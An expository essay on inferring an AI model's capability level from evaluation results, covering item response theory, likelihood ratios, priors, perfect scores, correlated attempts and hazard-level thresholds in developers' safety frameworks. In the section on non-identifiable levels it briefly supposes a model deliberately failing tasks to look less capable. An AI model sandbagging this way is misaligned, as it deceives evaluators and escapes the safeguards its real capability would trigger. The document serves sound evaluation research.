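# Estimating an AI model's capability level when evaluations cannot tell neighbouring levels apart

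## Capability levels, evaluation scores and what connects them

Evaluators test an artificial intelligence (AI) model by giving it a set of tasks, such as exam questions, programming problems or simulated attacks on a computer network, and recording which ones it passes. The result of this evaluation is a score, for example 11 passes out of 20. Developers and governments usually also want to know what the model can do in general, including on tasks that nobody has set it. This is called the model's latent capability because nobody observes it directly, and evaluators have to infer it from the results.

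A model's capability level is easy to infer from its score when weak and strong models would score very differently, but hard when two neighbouring levels would produce almost the same score. The results then hardly favour either level, so one extra pass can change the best estimate, and the estimate depends largely on what people believed about the model beforehand. This matters most for dangerous capabilities, because a developer's safeguards can depend on which of the two levels the model has.

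### Scores and latent capability

*AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), uses a thermometer to explain the difference between a score and a measurement. The height of the mercury is a score. People trust it as a measurement of temperature because they understand how mercury expands with heat. Evaluators often lack that kind of understanding of AI scores. If one model gets 86% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and another gets 84%, the gap could come from broader knowledge, better test-taking, the particular choice of questions or noise.

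A percentage score alone leaves out, among other things, how difficult the tasks were, and 80% on easy tasks is a different achievement from 80% on hard ones. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) counts a score as a capability only if the evaluation accounts for the tasks' demands or difficulty. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) sets further requirements, because most of the capabilities that people want to test in language models are theoretical properties, which no benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) captures straightforwardly. To infer such a property, evaluators need a theory of what it is and how it relates to other properties, as well as data on the measurable things that the theory links to it. They also have to test the theory, for instance by checking that two tests of the same property agree.

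Many evaluations run a model inside a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools, search and recover from errors. Truong and Koyejo point out that the estimated ability then belongs partly to the scaffold.

### Levels and thresholds

Capability may well vary smoothly, but many of the decisions that depend on it are discrete, such as whether to release a model or hold it back. Developers therefore divide capability into ordered levels and attach a response to each. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these arrangements as "if-then commitments", in which a developer takes a specific action if a model reaches a predefined capability threshold. A threshold here is the boundary between two levels at which the decision changes. Hazard levels are levels defined by the harm that a model could cause or enable.

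OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a typical case, defines two hazard levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model is at High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is at Critical if, without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working exploits for them. A model is also at Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a high-level goal.

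For a model at High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deployment and suitable security controls during development. For a model at Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release, and the 2025 text commits it to halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. Mistaking one level for the other could therefore lead OpenAI to halt development unnecessarily or to continue when it should have halted.

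OpenAI decides a model's capability level using both automated test scores and a holistic judgement of all the evidence. The tests have "indicative thresholds", results fixed in advance as signs that a model may have reached a level. The company treats the result of any one-time attempt to draw out a model's best performance as a lower bound on its capability, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model.

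OpenAI faced such a decision in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's upcoming model Astra did well enough in preliminary tests that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, though it had not yet classified the model there. It paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and kept testing. On 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed the model at Critical, the first to receive that designation. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, so the 2025 definitions may not last.

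### The theory behind a score

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that every evaluation score is already an inference. Anyone who reads a score as evidence of capability assumes some theory of what it means to be capable at the tasks, and evaluators usually leave that theory implicit. Jo and Wilson contrast general-purpose language models with an algorithm that detects a rare disease. The algorithm's purpose is clear, so its designers can choose measures that reflect it, namely how many true cases it finds and how many false alarms it raises. A general-purpose language model has no single job of this kind, and one question in a broad benchmark may require factual recall, command of language and several forms of reasoning at once.

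On their account, most AI evaluations implicitly follow classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century and treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. The theory assumes that the error averages zero and is uncorrelated with the true score. In practice, evaluators average the scores over all tasks, which assumes that every task is equally informative.

Item response theory treats ability as a hidden quantity. The chance of passing a task depends on both the ability and the task, so two models that pass the same percentage of tasks can receive different ability estimates if they fail different ones. Cognitive diagnostic models replace the single ability with a list of skills, and allow for the possibility that a test-taker who has the skills slips or one who lacks them guesses correctly. Bayesian network models also let some skills depend on others.

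Jo and Wilson applied all four theories to the same results, from seven small open-source language models on eight tasks. Classical test theory and item response theory produced mostly similar rankings of the models but different interpretations of their scores. For example, one Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks, but item response theory gave it a lower ability estimate on the task with easier questions. The two skill-based theories differed on social reasoning, where the Bayesian network gave markedly higher estimates. It included world knowledge as an extra skill, so it could attribute some of the failures to that. The experiment is small and cannot show which theory is right, and Jo and Wilson do not claim that it does, but it shows that the choice of theory can change the conclusion drawn from the same data.

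They also worry that these theories come from testing people and treat departures from the expected pattern as random. Language models often break this assumption, because changes in a question's wording, the text-generation settings or the surrounding conversation can shift performance systematically. Averaging over more tasks does not remove a shift that affects all of them in the same direction.

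Jo and Wilson consider two objections. The first comes from engineers who see benchmarks as quick tools for improving a product and tolerate ambiguous scores in exchange for speed. Jo and Wilson accept this use, but reply that stating assumptions prevents misreadings once people use the score for something else. The second comes from people who care only whether scores predict real-world outcomes. Jo and Wilson answer that prediction and interpretation complement each other. I would put this reply more strongly for hazard levels, because developers have to decide before any severe harm has happened, so there are few outcomes to check a prediction against.

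They end with an "Evaluation Card", a short form on which evaluators state what a higher score means, what structure the tasks have, and which sources of variation they model, average over or hold fixed. Where feasible, evaluators should also repeat the analysis under another plausible theory. If a model is above a threshold under one theory and below it under the other, the score is not enough to determine the model's level.

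### The logistic model

Item response theory is the usual way to connect ability with passes when tasks differ. Its two-parameter logistic model gives the chance that a model passes a task as

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is the task's discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of passing is exactly 0.50. If ability then rises by one unit, the chance rises to 0.88 with a discrimination of 2, to 0.73 with a discrimination of 1, and to only 0.55 with a discrimination of 0.2. A result on a task with such low discrimination is therefore weak evidence of whether the model improved.

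If all tasks have the same discrimination, the formula reduces to the Rasch model. Truong and Koyejo show that the total number of passes then contains all the information the results hold about ability, so it makes no difference which tasks the model passed. Ability has no natural zero, because adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Analysts therefore fix the scale by convention, for instance by setting the average to zero.

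### Likelihood, prior and posterior

The logistic model predicts results from ability, but evaluators need to do the reverse. For example, suppose an AI model is at either a lower level, where it passes each task with probability 0.3, or an upper level, where the probability is 0.8. It attempts five tasks and passes four.

The **likelihood** of a level is the probability of the observed results if the model were at that level:

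L(level) = P(results | level)

The vertical bar means "given". If the model has the same chance p of passing each task, and the outcome of one task does not affect another, the probability of k passes in n tasks is C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k tasks the model passes. For four passes in five tasks, this gives 0.028 at the lower level and 0.41 at the upper. Each number is the probability of that score at one level, not the probability of the level itself, so the two need not add up to 1.

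The **maximum-likelihood estimate** is the level under which the observed results are most probable:

estimate = the level that maximises L(level)

In the example it is the upper level. The estimate on its own does not show how close the runner-up came. For that, evaluators use the **likelihood ratio**, which divides the likelihood of one level by that of another:

LR = L(upper) / L(lower)

The ratio here is about 14, so the results are about 14 times as probable at the upper level as at the lower. If the ratio were near 1, the results would be almost no evidence for either level.

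The **prior** is the probability that someone gives to each level before seeing the results:

prior = P(level), with the probabilities of all levels adding up to 1

It might come from earlier models or from expert judgement. The **posterior** is the probability of each level after the results, and Bayes' theorem gives it:

P(level | results) = P(level) × L(level) / (the sum of P(level) × L(level) over all levels)

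If an evaluator gave the upper level a prior probability of 0.25, the posterior probability is about 0.83. The same rule is often easier to follow in odds, where the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. When the ratio is close to 1, the posterior is almost the same as the prior.

A **credible interval** is a range that contains the true ability with a stated posterior probability, often 95%:

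P(lower end ≤ θ ≤ upper end | results) = 0.95

When capability is divided into separate levels rather than measured on a continuous scale, the counterpart of a 95% credible interval is a set of levels whose posterior probabilities add up to at least 0.95. In the example, the set has to include both levels because the more probable one has a posterior probability of only 0.83.

### A model at one of four levels

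The following sections use a slightly larger example, in which a model is at one of four capability levels and evaluators give it 20 similar tasks. The developer must add safeguards if the model is at level 3 or above, so the threshold lies between levels 2 and 3.

| Level | Chance of passing a typical task | Average number of passes in 20 | Safeguards required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 2 | No |
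| 2 | 0.50 | 10 | No |
| 3 | 0.54 | 10.8 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.90 | 18 | Yes |

In the logistic model, with discrimination at 1 and difficulty at 0, these chances correspond to abilities of about −2.20, 0, 0.16 and 2.20. Levels 2 and 3 are only 0.16 units apart, while the other neighbouring levels are more than two units apart. Levels 2 and 3 could differ little in ability, or the tasks could discriminate poorly between them, perhaps because they barely test the skill that makes a model at level 3 more dangerous. The formula contains only the product of discrimination and the gap between ability and difficulty, so both explanations fit the four chances of passing equally well. In either case, the difference in possible harm between the two levels may be large.

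The evaluators' job is easier in this example than in real tests. The example assumes that they know the four chances exactly, that the tasks are equally difficult and that one outcome does not affect another. They must judge from the number of passes alone whether the model is above the threshold.

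## Why the data stop separating neighbouring levels, and why the estimate becomes unstable

### One pass across the threshold

Suppose the model in the four-level example passes 10 of its 20 tasks. This score is slightly more probable at level 2 than at level 3, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is level 2 and the developer does not have to add safeguards. If the model passes one more task, the estimate becomes level 3 and the developer does have to add them. The evidence has barely changed:

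| Passes in 20 | Likelihood of level 2 | Likelihood of level 3 | Ratio of level 3 to level 2 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.160 | 0.128 | 0.80 | Level 2 |
| 10 | 0.176 | 0.165 | 0.94 | Level 2 |
| 11 | 0.160 | 0.176 | 1.10 | Level 3 |
| 12 | 0.120 | 0.155 | 1.29 | Level 3 |

For k passes, the ratio is

LR = (0.54 / 0.50)^k × (0.46 / 0.50)^(20 − k)

so each extra pass multiplies it by only 1.17, but the estimate changes as soon as the ratio crosses 1.

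The same 20 tasks separate the other levels well. A score of 10 passes is about 27,000 times as probable at level 2 as at level 1 or level 4. The estimate also jumps from level 3 to level 4, at 15 passes, but there each extra pass multiplies the likelihood ratio of level 4 to level 3 by 7.7. Fourteen passes favour level 3 by about 7 to 1 and sixteen favour level 4 by about 8 to 1, so 15 is the only ambiguous score. By contrast, for any score from 6 to 14 passes, the estimate is level 2 or level 3, and the results never favour one over the other by more than about 2 to 1.

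As a result, the estimate puts the model on the wrong side of the threshold almost as often as a coin toss would. A model at level 2 passes 11 or more tasks 41% of the time, and a model at level 3 passes 10 or fewer 44% of the time. If a developer evaluated a level 2 model twice, with fresh tasks each time, the two results would lead to different safeguard decisions 48% of the time.

### Causes of a flat likelihood

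Two levels have nearly equal likelihoods when a model would pass each task at nearly the same rate at either level. The simplest cause is that the tasks are too easy. On 20 tasks of difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, a model with an ability of 4 passes 19.6 on average and one with an ability of 5 passes 19.9. Both scores are near the ceiling, so evaluators need harder tasks to tell the models apart. Tasks that are too hard create a floor, where models at both levels fail nearly every task.

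A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish between models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions, cites a study by Akhtar and colleagues that found signs of saturation on nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks.

The likelihood can also be flat when the average score is far from 0% or 100%, if the suite has a gap in difficulty. On 20 tasks of difficulty 0, models at two levels with abilities of −1 and 1 would pass 5.4 and 14.6 tasks on average, which is easy to tell apart. If ten of the tasks instead have difficulty −5 and ten have difficulty 5, the averages become 9.8 and 10.2, because no task is in the range where the two levels' pass rates differ much. At either level, the model has an 81% chance of passing all the easy tasks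 and failing all the hard ones, and the likelihood ratio for that score of 50% is exactly 1.

Checking scores on individual tasks would expose the gap. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several cognitive domains, reports the share of prompts on which each model's average score is exactly 1 and the share on which it is exactly 0. Even the strongest models had perfect scores on only a small fraction of the prompts. In the example with a gap, the model would average exactly 1 or exactly 0 on nearly every task.

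Tasks can also have the right difficulty but weak discrimination. If the tasks of difficulty 0 had a discrimination of 0.2 instead of 1, the levels with abilities of −1 and 1 would pass 45% and 55% of them. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fits the two-parameter logistic model to language models' results on eight safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as a pass. The fitted discriminations vary roughly tenfold within each benchmark, and statistical tests reject the Rasch model's assumption that they are equal.

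In the extreme case, a task's discrimination is zero, and models of every ability have the same chance of passing it. Analysts sometimes have to prevent their software from estimating a discrimination of zero. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) keeps every discrimination between 1/15 and 15, because without the lower bound the estimates can drift towards zero.

### Perfect scores

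Maximum likelihood breaks down completely when a model passes every task. Suppose that a model passes all of ten tasks with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. The likelihood of an ability θ is then

L(θ) = [1 / (1 + exp(−θ))]^10

This gives a likelihood of 0.62 for an ability of 3, 0.94 for 5 and 1.00, after rounding, for 8. The likelihood keeps rising towards 1 as ability increases, so there is no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. In practice, as Truong and Koyejo note, the estimate is infinite or very large. If the model had failed one of the ten tasks, the estimate would have been 2.20.

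A perfect score is still good evidence against low abilities. A model with an ability of 0 would get one about once in a thousand attempts, and a model with an ability below 1.05 would get one less than 5% of the time. Evaluators can therefore report 1.05 as a lower bound, but they cannot derive an upper bound from a perfect score.

Dividing capability into levels only hides this problem. A finite list always has a best-supported level, but after a perfect score that level is the highest one. If the developer added a fifth level with a higher chance of passing each task, the estimate would move up to it without any new data.

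### Standard errors and bootstrap intervals

Evaluators often attach a standard error to an ability estimate to show how uncertain it is. They usually calculate it from the Fisher information, which is the expected curvature of the log-likelihood, meaning how sharply it bends at a given ability. If the curve is sharp, abilities a little further away fit the results much worse. In the logistic model, the information is a sum over the tasks:

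I(θ) = sum of a² × P × (1 − P)

standard error ≈ 1 / √I(θ)

Here P is the chance of passing each task at ability θ. The term P × (1 − P) is largest when P is 0.5, so a task is most informative when the model is equally likely to pass or fail. Truong and Koyejo give the example of asking a frontier model for 1 + 1, or a small model for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Both outcomes are nearly certain, so we would learn almost nothing from either answer. Because discrimination is squared, a task with ten times the discrimination provides a hundred times the information at the same chance of passing.

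The 20 tasks in the four-level example provide information of 5 at level 2, which gives a standard error of 0.45, nearly three times the gap of 0.16 between levels 2 and 3. After 10 passes, a 95% interval would run from about −0.88 to 0.88, which includes both middle levels and excludes the outer two. The standard error describes the uncertainty well here, provided it is read together with the estimate.

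The standard error formula for ability fails at a perfect score because it assumes that the log-likelihood has a peak and is roughly parabolic around it, and here there is no peak. For the ten tasks that the model passed, the standard error is 1.5 at an ability of 3, 3.9 at an ability of 5 and 17 at an ability of 8, and it keeps growing without limit. If evaluators instead work with the pass rate p, the usual formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives a standard error of zero because p is 1, so the same ten passes seem to show perfect certainty.

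The bootstrap, another common method, fails here too. Evaluators draw many new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and see how much the estimate varies. If the observed results are ten passes, every new sample is also ten passes, so the estimate never varies and the interval has no width.

Bootstrap results are also easy to misread when the score is not perfect. If a model passes 11 tasks in 20, about 59% of the bootstrap samples will contain at least 11 passes and put it above the threshold. This percentage reflects how much the estimate might vary from one sample to the next, not the probability that the model needs safeguards. Someone who thought levels 2 and 3 equally likely beforehand, and ruled out the others, should raise that probability only from 50% to 52%, because the likelihood ratio is 1.10.

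These problems also arise with imperfect scores. By the central limit theorem (CLT), the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, find that error bars based on this approximation are appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of examples but usually far too narrow for small, specialised ones, for which they recommend other frequentist and Bayesian methods. When the pass rates are known and the question is which of two levels a model has, evaluators can avoid the approximation by reporting the likelihood ratio.

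### Bias-reduced estimates

Statisticians also have ways to keep the estimate finite. Maximum-likelihood estimates of ability are biased in small samples, typically too high for strong test-takers and too low for weak ones. Warm (1989) introduced a weighted estimate for item response theory that removes most of this bias, and Firth (1993) developed a more general correction. For a logistic model with known task parameters, both methods choose the ability that maximises

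L(θ) × √I(θ)

The second factor shrinks as ability moves far from the difficulty of the tasks, which keeps the estimate finite. When all tasks have the same difficulty and a discrimination of 1, the correction is equivalent to adding half a pass and half a failure to the results. For ten passes in ten tasks of difficulty 0, the estimate becomes ln(10.5/0.5), or 3.04.

This number is finite, but it mostly reflects the length of the test. A model that passes 20 out of 20 such tasks gets 3.71 and one that passes 100 out of 100 gets 5.30, so the estimate for a model that never fails rises each time the evaluators add more easy tasks. The probability of ten passes is 0.63 at an ability of 3.04 and almost 1 at an ability of 8, so the passes are no evidence against the higher value. The correction gives the lower value because it is designed to reduce the average error over many tests. Mathematically,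 the added factor is a prior, although it comes from the design of the test and not from knowledge about the model.

Bias reduction helps even less with levels 2 and 3. With 10 passes in 20, the estimate is 0 with or without the correction, and with 11 passes the correction only lowers it from 0.20 to 0.19. Level 2 has an ability of 0 and level 3 an ability of 0.16, so one more pass still moves the estimate from one level to the other. These levels are hard to separate because the data contain too little information, and bias contributes little.

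### How many trials separate two levels

More trials do help, because a likelihood ratio can grow large even if each trial adds very little. When the model is at level 3, an independent trial adds on average

D = 0.54 × ln(0.54 / 0.50) + 0.46 × ln(0.46 / 0.50) ≈ 0.0032

to the logarithm of the ratio. A likelihood ratio of 20 to 1, which would turn even odds into a probability of 95%, has a logarithm of about 3.00. The evaluators can expect to reach it after about 935 trials. With 20 trials, the corresponding figure is only 1.07 to 1.

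Even 935 trials would not guarantee a correct answer, because that figure is an average and the evidence varies from run to run. If the model was at level 3, the results would still favour level 2 about 11% of the time. The evaluators would need about 1,700 trials to reduce the chance of error to 5% for both levels.

Improving the tasks is much more efficient than adding more of them. If a model at level 2 passed a task with probability 0.2 and a model at level 3 passed it with probability 0.6, the expected evidence would reach 20 to 1 after about 8 trials if the model was really at level 3, or 9 if it was at level 2. For small gaps, D, the expected log-likelihood ratio per trial, is about half the Fisher information from one task multiplied by the square of the difference in ability. That information grows with the square of the task's discrimination, so doubling the discrimination cuts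 the number of trials to roughly a quarter.

With the abilities of levels 2 and 3 held fixed, tasks with pass rates of 0.2 at level 2 and 0.6 at level 3 would need about 11 times the discrimination of the original tasks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports a similar ratio between the most and least discriminating tasks within a single benchmark, so the improvement is large but not absurd. Evaluators would have to find tasks that depend on what a level 3 model can do and a level 2 model cannot.

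Truong and Koyejo recommend choosing tasks by computerised adaptive testing to make evaluation more efficient. After each result, the software updates the ability estimate and picks the next task with the most Fisher information at that estimate. A developer who only needs to know whether a model is above a threshold could instead choose the tasks most informative at that threshold. Both approaches need tasks whose difficulties are already known, which is a problem for a new benchmark.

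Evaluators usually have to estimate the pass rates for each level from earlier models, of which there are few. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that task parameters estimated from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those estimated from large samples of people. Even if a hundred models at level 2 had attempted a task, its estimated pass rate would have a standard error of about 0.05, more than the difference between 0.50 and 0.54. These errors partly cancel over many tasks if they are independent. But if all the estimated pass rates for level 2 were 0.04 too low, a model at level 2 would look like one at level 3, and more trials would make the evaluators more confident in that wrong answer.

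### Repeated attempts at the same tasks

It is tempting to reach 935 trials by having the model attempt each of its 20 tasks many times. Repeated attempts at the same task are usually correlated, however, because a model that solves a task once is more likely to solve it again. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this as the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. If a model makes n attempts in total, with m attempts at each task, they are worth about

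effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. With 20 tasks, 8 attempts at each and a correlation of 0.6, the 160 attempts count as about 31 trials. Further repetition hardly helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed the number of tasks divided by ρ, which is 33 in this case. To get the equivalent of 935 independent trials at the same correlation, evaluators would need at least 561 different tasks, no matter how often the model attempted each one.

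A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents up to 64 attempts at each question in GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use at three levels of difficulty, and FRAMES, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts from several documents. The correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES. Over the GAIA range, 160 attempts at 20 tasks would provide about as much information as 25 to 51 independent trials.

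The lowest correlation in that range came from GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, where it was right only 6.6% of the time and most of the variation was between attempts at the same question. The highest came from GPT-5 on the easiest questions. Mustahsan and colleagues regard a high correlation as a sign of reliability because the agent behaves consistently, but that consistency also means a second attempt at the same question adds less evidence.

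Their formula for the variance of an average score leads to the same advice about how to spend a budget. It is

variance = (variance between tasks) / (number of tasks) + (variance within tasks) / (number of attempts)

If the total number of attempts is fixed, the second term stays the same and only more tasks can reduce the first. In the paper's example, where the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, 100 tasks with 4 attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 attempts each. The paper's earlier, simpler standard error treats all attempts as independent, so for 20 tasks with 8 attempts each it would be too small by a factor of about 2.3.

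Different tasks can also be correlated, for example if several programming problems come from the same code repository. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) is about planning evaluations to account for this.

Unlike a ceiling, correlation may go unnoticed. If evaluators multiply the probabilities of all 160 attempts as if they were independent, the calculated likelihood ratio can look decisive when the true one is close to 1. This problem does not arise if they know exactly how likely a model at each level is to pass each task. They can then treat repeated attempts as independent, because the calculation already accounts for differences between tasks.

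### Evidence beyond passes and failures

An evaluation also produces transcripts, which record how the model went about each task. Two models that pass every task might still approach them differently. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tests whether these differences reveal anything about ability on harder tasks.

The researchers simulated saturation using real results in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. For each half-year, they treated the tasks that all three of the previous half-year's strongest models had solved as the saturated part of the benchmark. They then tried to predict each new model's ability on the remaining tasks from its successful transcripts alone. The best method had a language model compare pairs of transcripts, one from a new model and one from an earlier model of known ability. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, its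 average squared error was 0.26, about a fifth that of a baseline that used only scores. Three other methods, including one in which a language model graded transcripts one at a time, were not significantly better than the baseline.

The comparison somewhat favours the transcripts. Because every new model had a perfect score on the saturated tasks, the baseline gave each of them the average ability of the earlier models. Newer models tend to be stronger, so a forecast that continued the trend might have done better.

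Pairwise comparison was also unreliable when the researchers repeated the test on older models, failing to beat the baseline in four of the ten periods they examined for mathematics and science. It underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025 and work through a problem at length before answering. The method depends on new models resembling old ones, but a developer would most want an independent measurement when a model is of a new kind. Still, comparing transcripts can separate models with identical scores, which no statistical treatment of the scores could do.

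### Levels that no amount of data can separate

With pass rates of 0.50 and 0.54, enough independent trials will separate levels 2 and 3. If both rates were exactly 0.50, the likelihood ratio would be 1 after every possible result, so no number of trials could separate them. Statisticians call two such levels non-identifiable. This could happen if no task in the suite required the skill that distinguishes level 3, or if a model at level 3 deliberately failed just often enough to look like one at level 2.

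A quantity can be identifiable and still be hard to estimate from a realistic amount of data. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) models an agent's choices using its beliefs, the value it places on each outcome, and how closely its choices follow from the two. In simulations, the last of these was easy to estimate, but beliefs and values were not, because a change in one could almost cancel a change in the other. Adding gambles with known probabilities made the values identifiable in principle, but at realistic sample sizes it narrowed their credible intervals by less than 1%.

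Item response theory has its own identification problem when analysts must estimate the tasks' parameters and the distribution of ability among test-takers from the same results. Analysts often assume, perhaps wrongly, that ability follows a normal distribution. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, study identifiability without this assumption, setting aside harmless ambiguities such as where to put zero on the ability scale.

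They first show that, for almost any set of task parameters, a slightly different set combined with a slightly different distribution of ability predicts exactly the same data. Fixing any finite number of the distribution's moments (features such as its average and spread) does not help, because the two distributions can agree on all the fixed moments.

Their second result is that this ambiguity becomes tiny as the number of tasks grows. With p tasks, the largest possible difference between two sets of task parameters that predict the same data is at most

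C × exp(−c × (log p)²)

where C and c are positive constants. This falls faster than any fixed power of p, such as 1/p or 1/p². In one of their simulations with a single ability, the ambiguity was already about 10⁻³⁴ with six tasks, although it was larger with three abilities. The remaining uncertainty about the distribution of ability shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√p.

Evaluators therefore rarely have reason to distrust task parameters from a large benchmark just because they are not exactly identified. Cui and Xu's bound does not reduce errors from having too few models, and the result does not concern the level of any one model. A suite can have almost perfectly identified task parameters and still leave levels 2 and 3 indistinguishable, because none of its tasks discriminates between them.

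The result also depends on knowing how many separate abilities the tasks measure, and on each ability substantially affecting results across the suite. Cui and Xu need the first condition because they show that, if an additional ability has only a weak effect, a statistical model that includes it can predict exactly the same data as one that omits it and slightly changes the distribution of the others. A dangerous skill that the tasks barely exercise could be such an ability. More tasks of the same sort might never reveal it, so evaluators would have to write tasks that an AI model cannot pass without it.

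## What prior information adds when the likelihood is flat

When the results cannot separate two levels, evaluators may still have good reason to think one more probable, for instance because most similar models turned out to be at the lower level. Bayes' theorem combines this prior information with the results, but a likelihood ratio close to 1 leaves the prior odds almost unchanged. The evaluators then get a probability for each level, but it comes almost entirely from what they believed before the test.

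### Posterior probabilities in the four-level example

After 10 or 11 passes in 20, only levels 2 and 3 remain plausible, and the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1. The table shows the probability that three evaluators with different priors assign to level 3.

| Prior odds against level 3, relative to level 2 | Before the test | After 10 passes | After 11 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
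| 3:1 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 10:1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The eleventh pass moves the maximum-likelihood estimate across the threshold but changes these probabilities by at most four percentage points, because the prior dominates the posterior. The results also don't bring the evaluators closer together. The first and last evaluators' odds differ by a factor of ten both before and after the test, because both evaluators multiply their odds by the same ratio.

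### A prior on ability after a perfect score

A prior can also rescue the estimate for the model that passed all ten tasks of difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, where maximum likelihood gives no finite answer. Suppose that the evaluators' prior for ability is a normal distribution centred on 0 with standard deviation s. The most probable ability after the test is the value that maximises

L(θ) × exp(−θ² / (2s²))

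The likelihood rises towards 1 as ability increases and the prior density falls towards 0, so their product has a peak. The peak is at about 1.6 when the prior's standard deviation is 1, at 3.3 when it is 3, and at 5.2 when it is 10. The prior makes the estimate finite, but it also largely determines its value.

With either of the two narrower priors, the probability that the model's ability is below 0 falls from 50% before the test to less than 1% afterwards. At high abilities, where the likelihood is flat, the result depends much more on the prior. The probability after the test that the model's ability is above 3 is about 3% with a prior standard deviation of 1 and 69% with a standard deviation of 3.

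### Why no prior is neutral

Evaluators who want to avoid this influence might give every level the same prior probability. In the four-level example, the model then has a 50% probability of being at level 3 or 4 and needing safeguards. If the developer splits level 4 into two levels, three of the five levels are above the threshold, and the probability rises to 60% even though nobody has learned anything about the model.

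That split stops mattering after 11 passes because the results rule out both halves of level 4, but a split where the likelihood is flat still matters. If the developer divides level 3 into two levels with the same pass rate of 0.54, equal weights raise the combined probability of the two halves after 11 passes from 0.52 to 0.69. Dividing level 2 instead lowers the probability of level 3 to 0.36. Developers usually draw these boundaries to suit their safeguards, so there is no reason to expect equal weights to reflect how common each level is.

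A continuous scale has the same problem. One evaluator could spread the prior evenly over pass rates from 0 to 1, another could spread it evenly over abilities from −4 to 4, and both could call their prior flat. On tasks of difficulty 0, the probability of a pass rate above 0.9 is 10% under the first prior and 23% under the second. After ten passes in ten tasks, the most probable ability is 2.40 under the first prior. Under the second it is 4, only because the range ends there.

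Removing the limits of the range does not help, because a prior spread evenly over all abilities gives no valid posterior. The likelihood stays near 1 as ability increases, so the total area under the curve is infinite. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, warns that when the data cannot determine every parameter, priors whose total is infinite can lead to posteriors whose total is also infinite.

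A prior that looks uninformative can also produce misleadingly precise results. *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models* (Giacomini and Kitagawa, 2020) discusses models that economists use to estimate how an economy responds to a shock, such as an unexpected rise in interest rates. Many different responses often fit the data equally well. Most researchers choose among them with a supposedly non-informative prior, and the paper cites a warning by Baumeister and Hamilton that the results can then look much more informative than the data are.

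### What large samples can revise

More data usually reduce the influence of a prior, so evaluators who start with different odds eventually agree. In the four-level example, after about 935 independent trials on a level 3 model, an evaluator with even prior odds could expect to be 95% sure it is at level 3. To be equally sure, an evaluator with prior odds of 10:1 against level 3 would need a likelihood ratio ten times larger, which takes about 1,650 trials.

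They would never agree if both levels had a pass rate of exactly 0.50. Giacomini and Kitagawa divide the prior for such cases into a part that the data revise and a part that they cannot. For levels 2 and 3, their formula becomes

P(level 3 | results) = P(level 2 or 3 | results) × P(level 3 | level 2 or 3)

The data revise the probability that the model is at one of the two middle levels, but the share of that probability that belongs to level 3 stays at its prior value however many tasks the model attempts.

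The probability of level 3 can still change a great deal. If all four levels start at 25% and the model passes 10 of 20 tasks, level 3 rises to 50% because levels 1 and 4 drop out. Levels 2 and 3 remain equally likely, as they were before the test, so the result does not favour level 3 over level 2. Poirier describes the general rule as the lack of a "Bayesian free lunch". A full prior always makes it possible to analyse a non-identified model, but the prior and posterior are identical for some quantities.

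The first factor can change very quickly as the sample grows. *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* shows that, for a class of economic models, the posterior shrinks exponentially outside the region compatible with the data but stays above a positive constant inside it. In the four-level example, going from 10 passes in 20 to 20 passes in 40 raises the likelihood ratio of level 2 to level 1 from about 27,000 to about 750 million.

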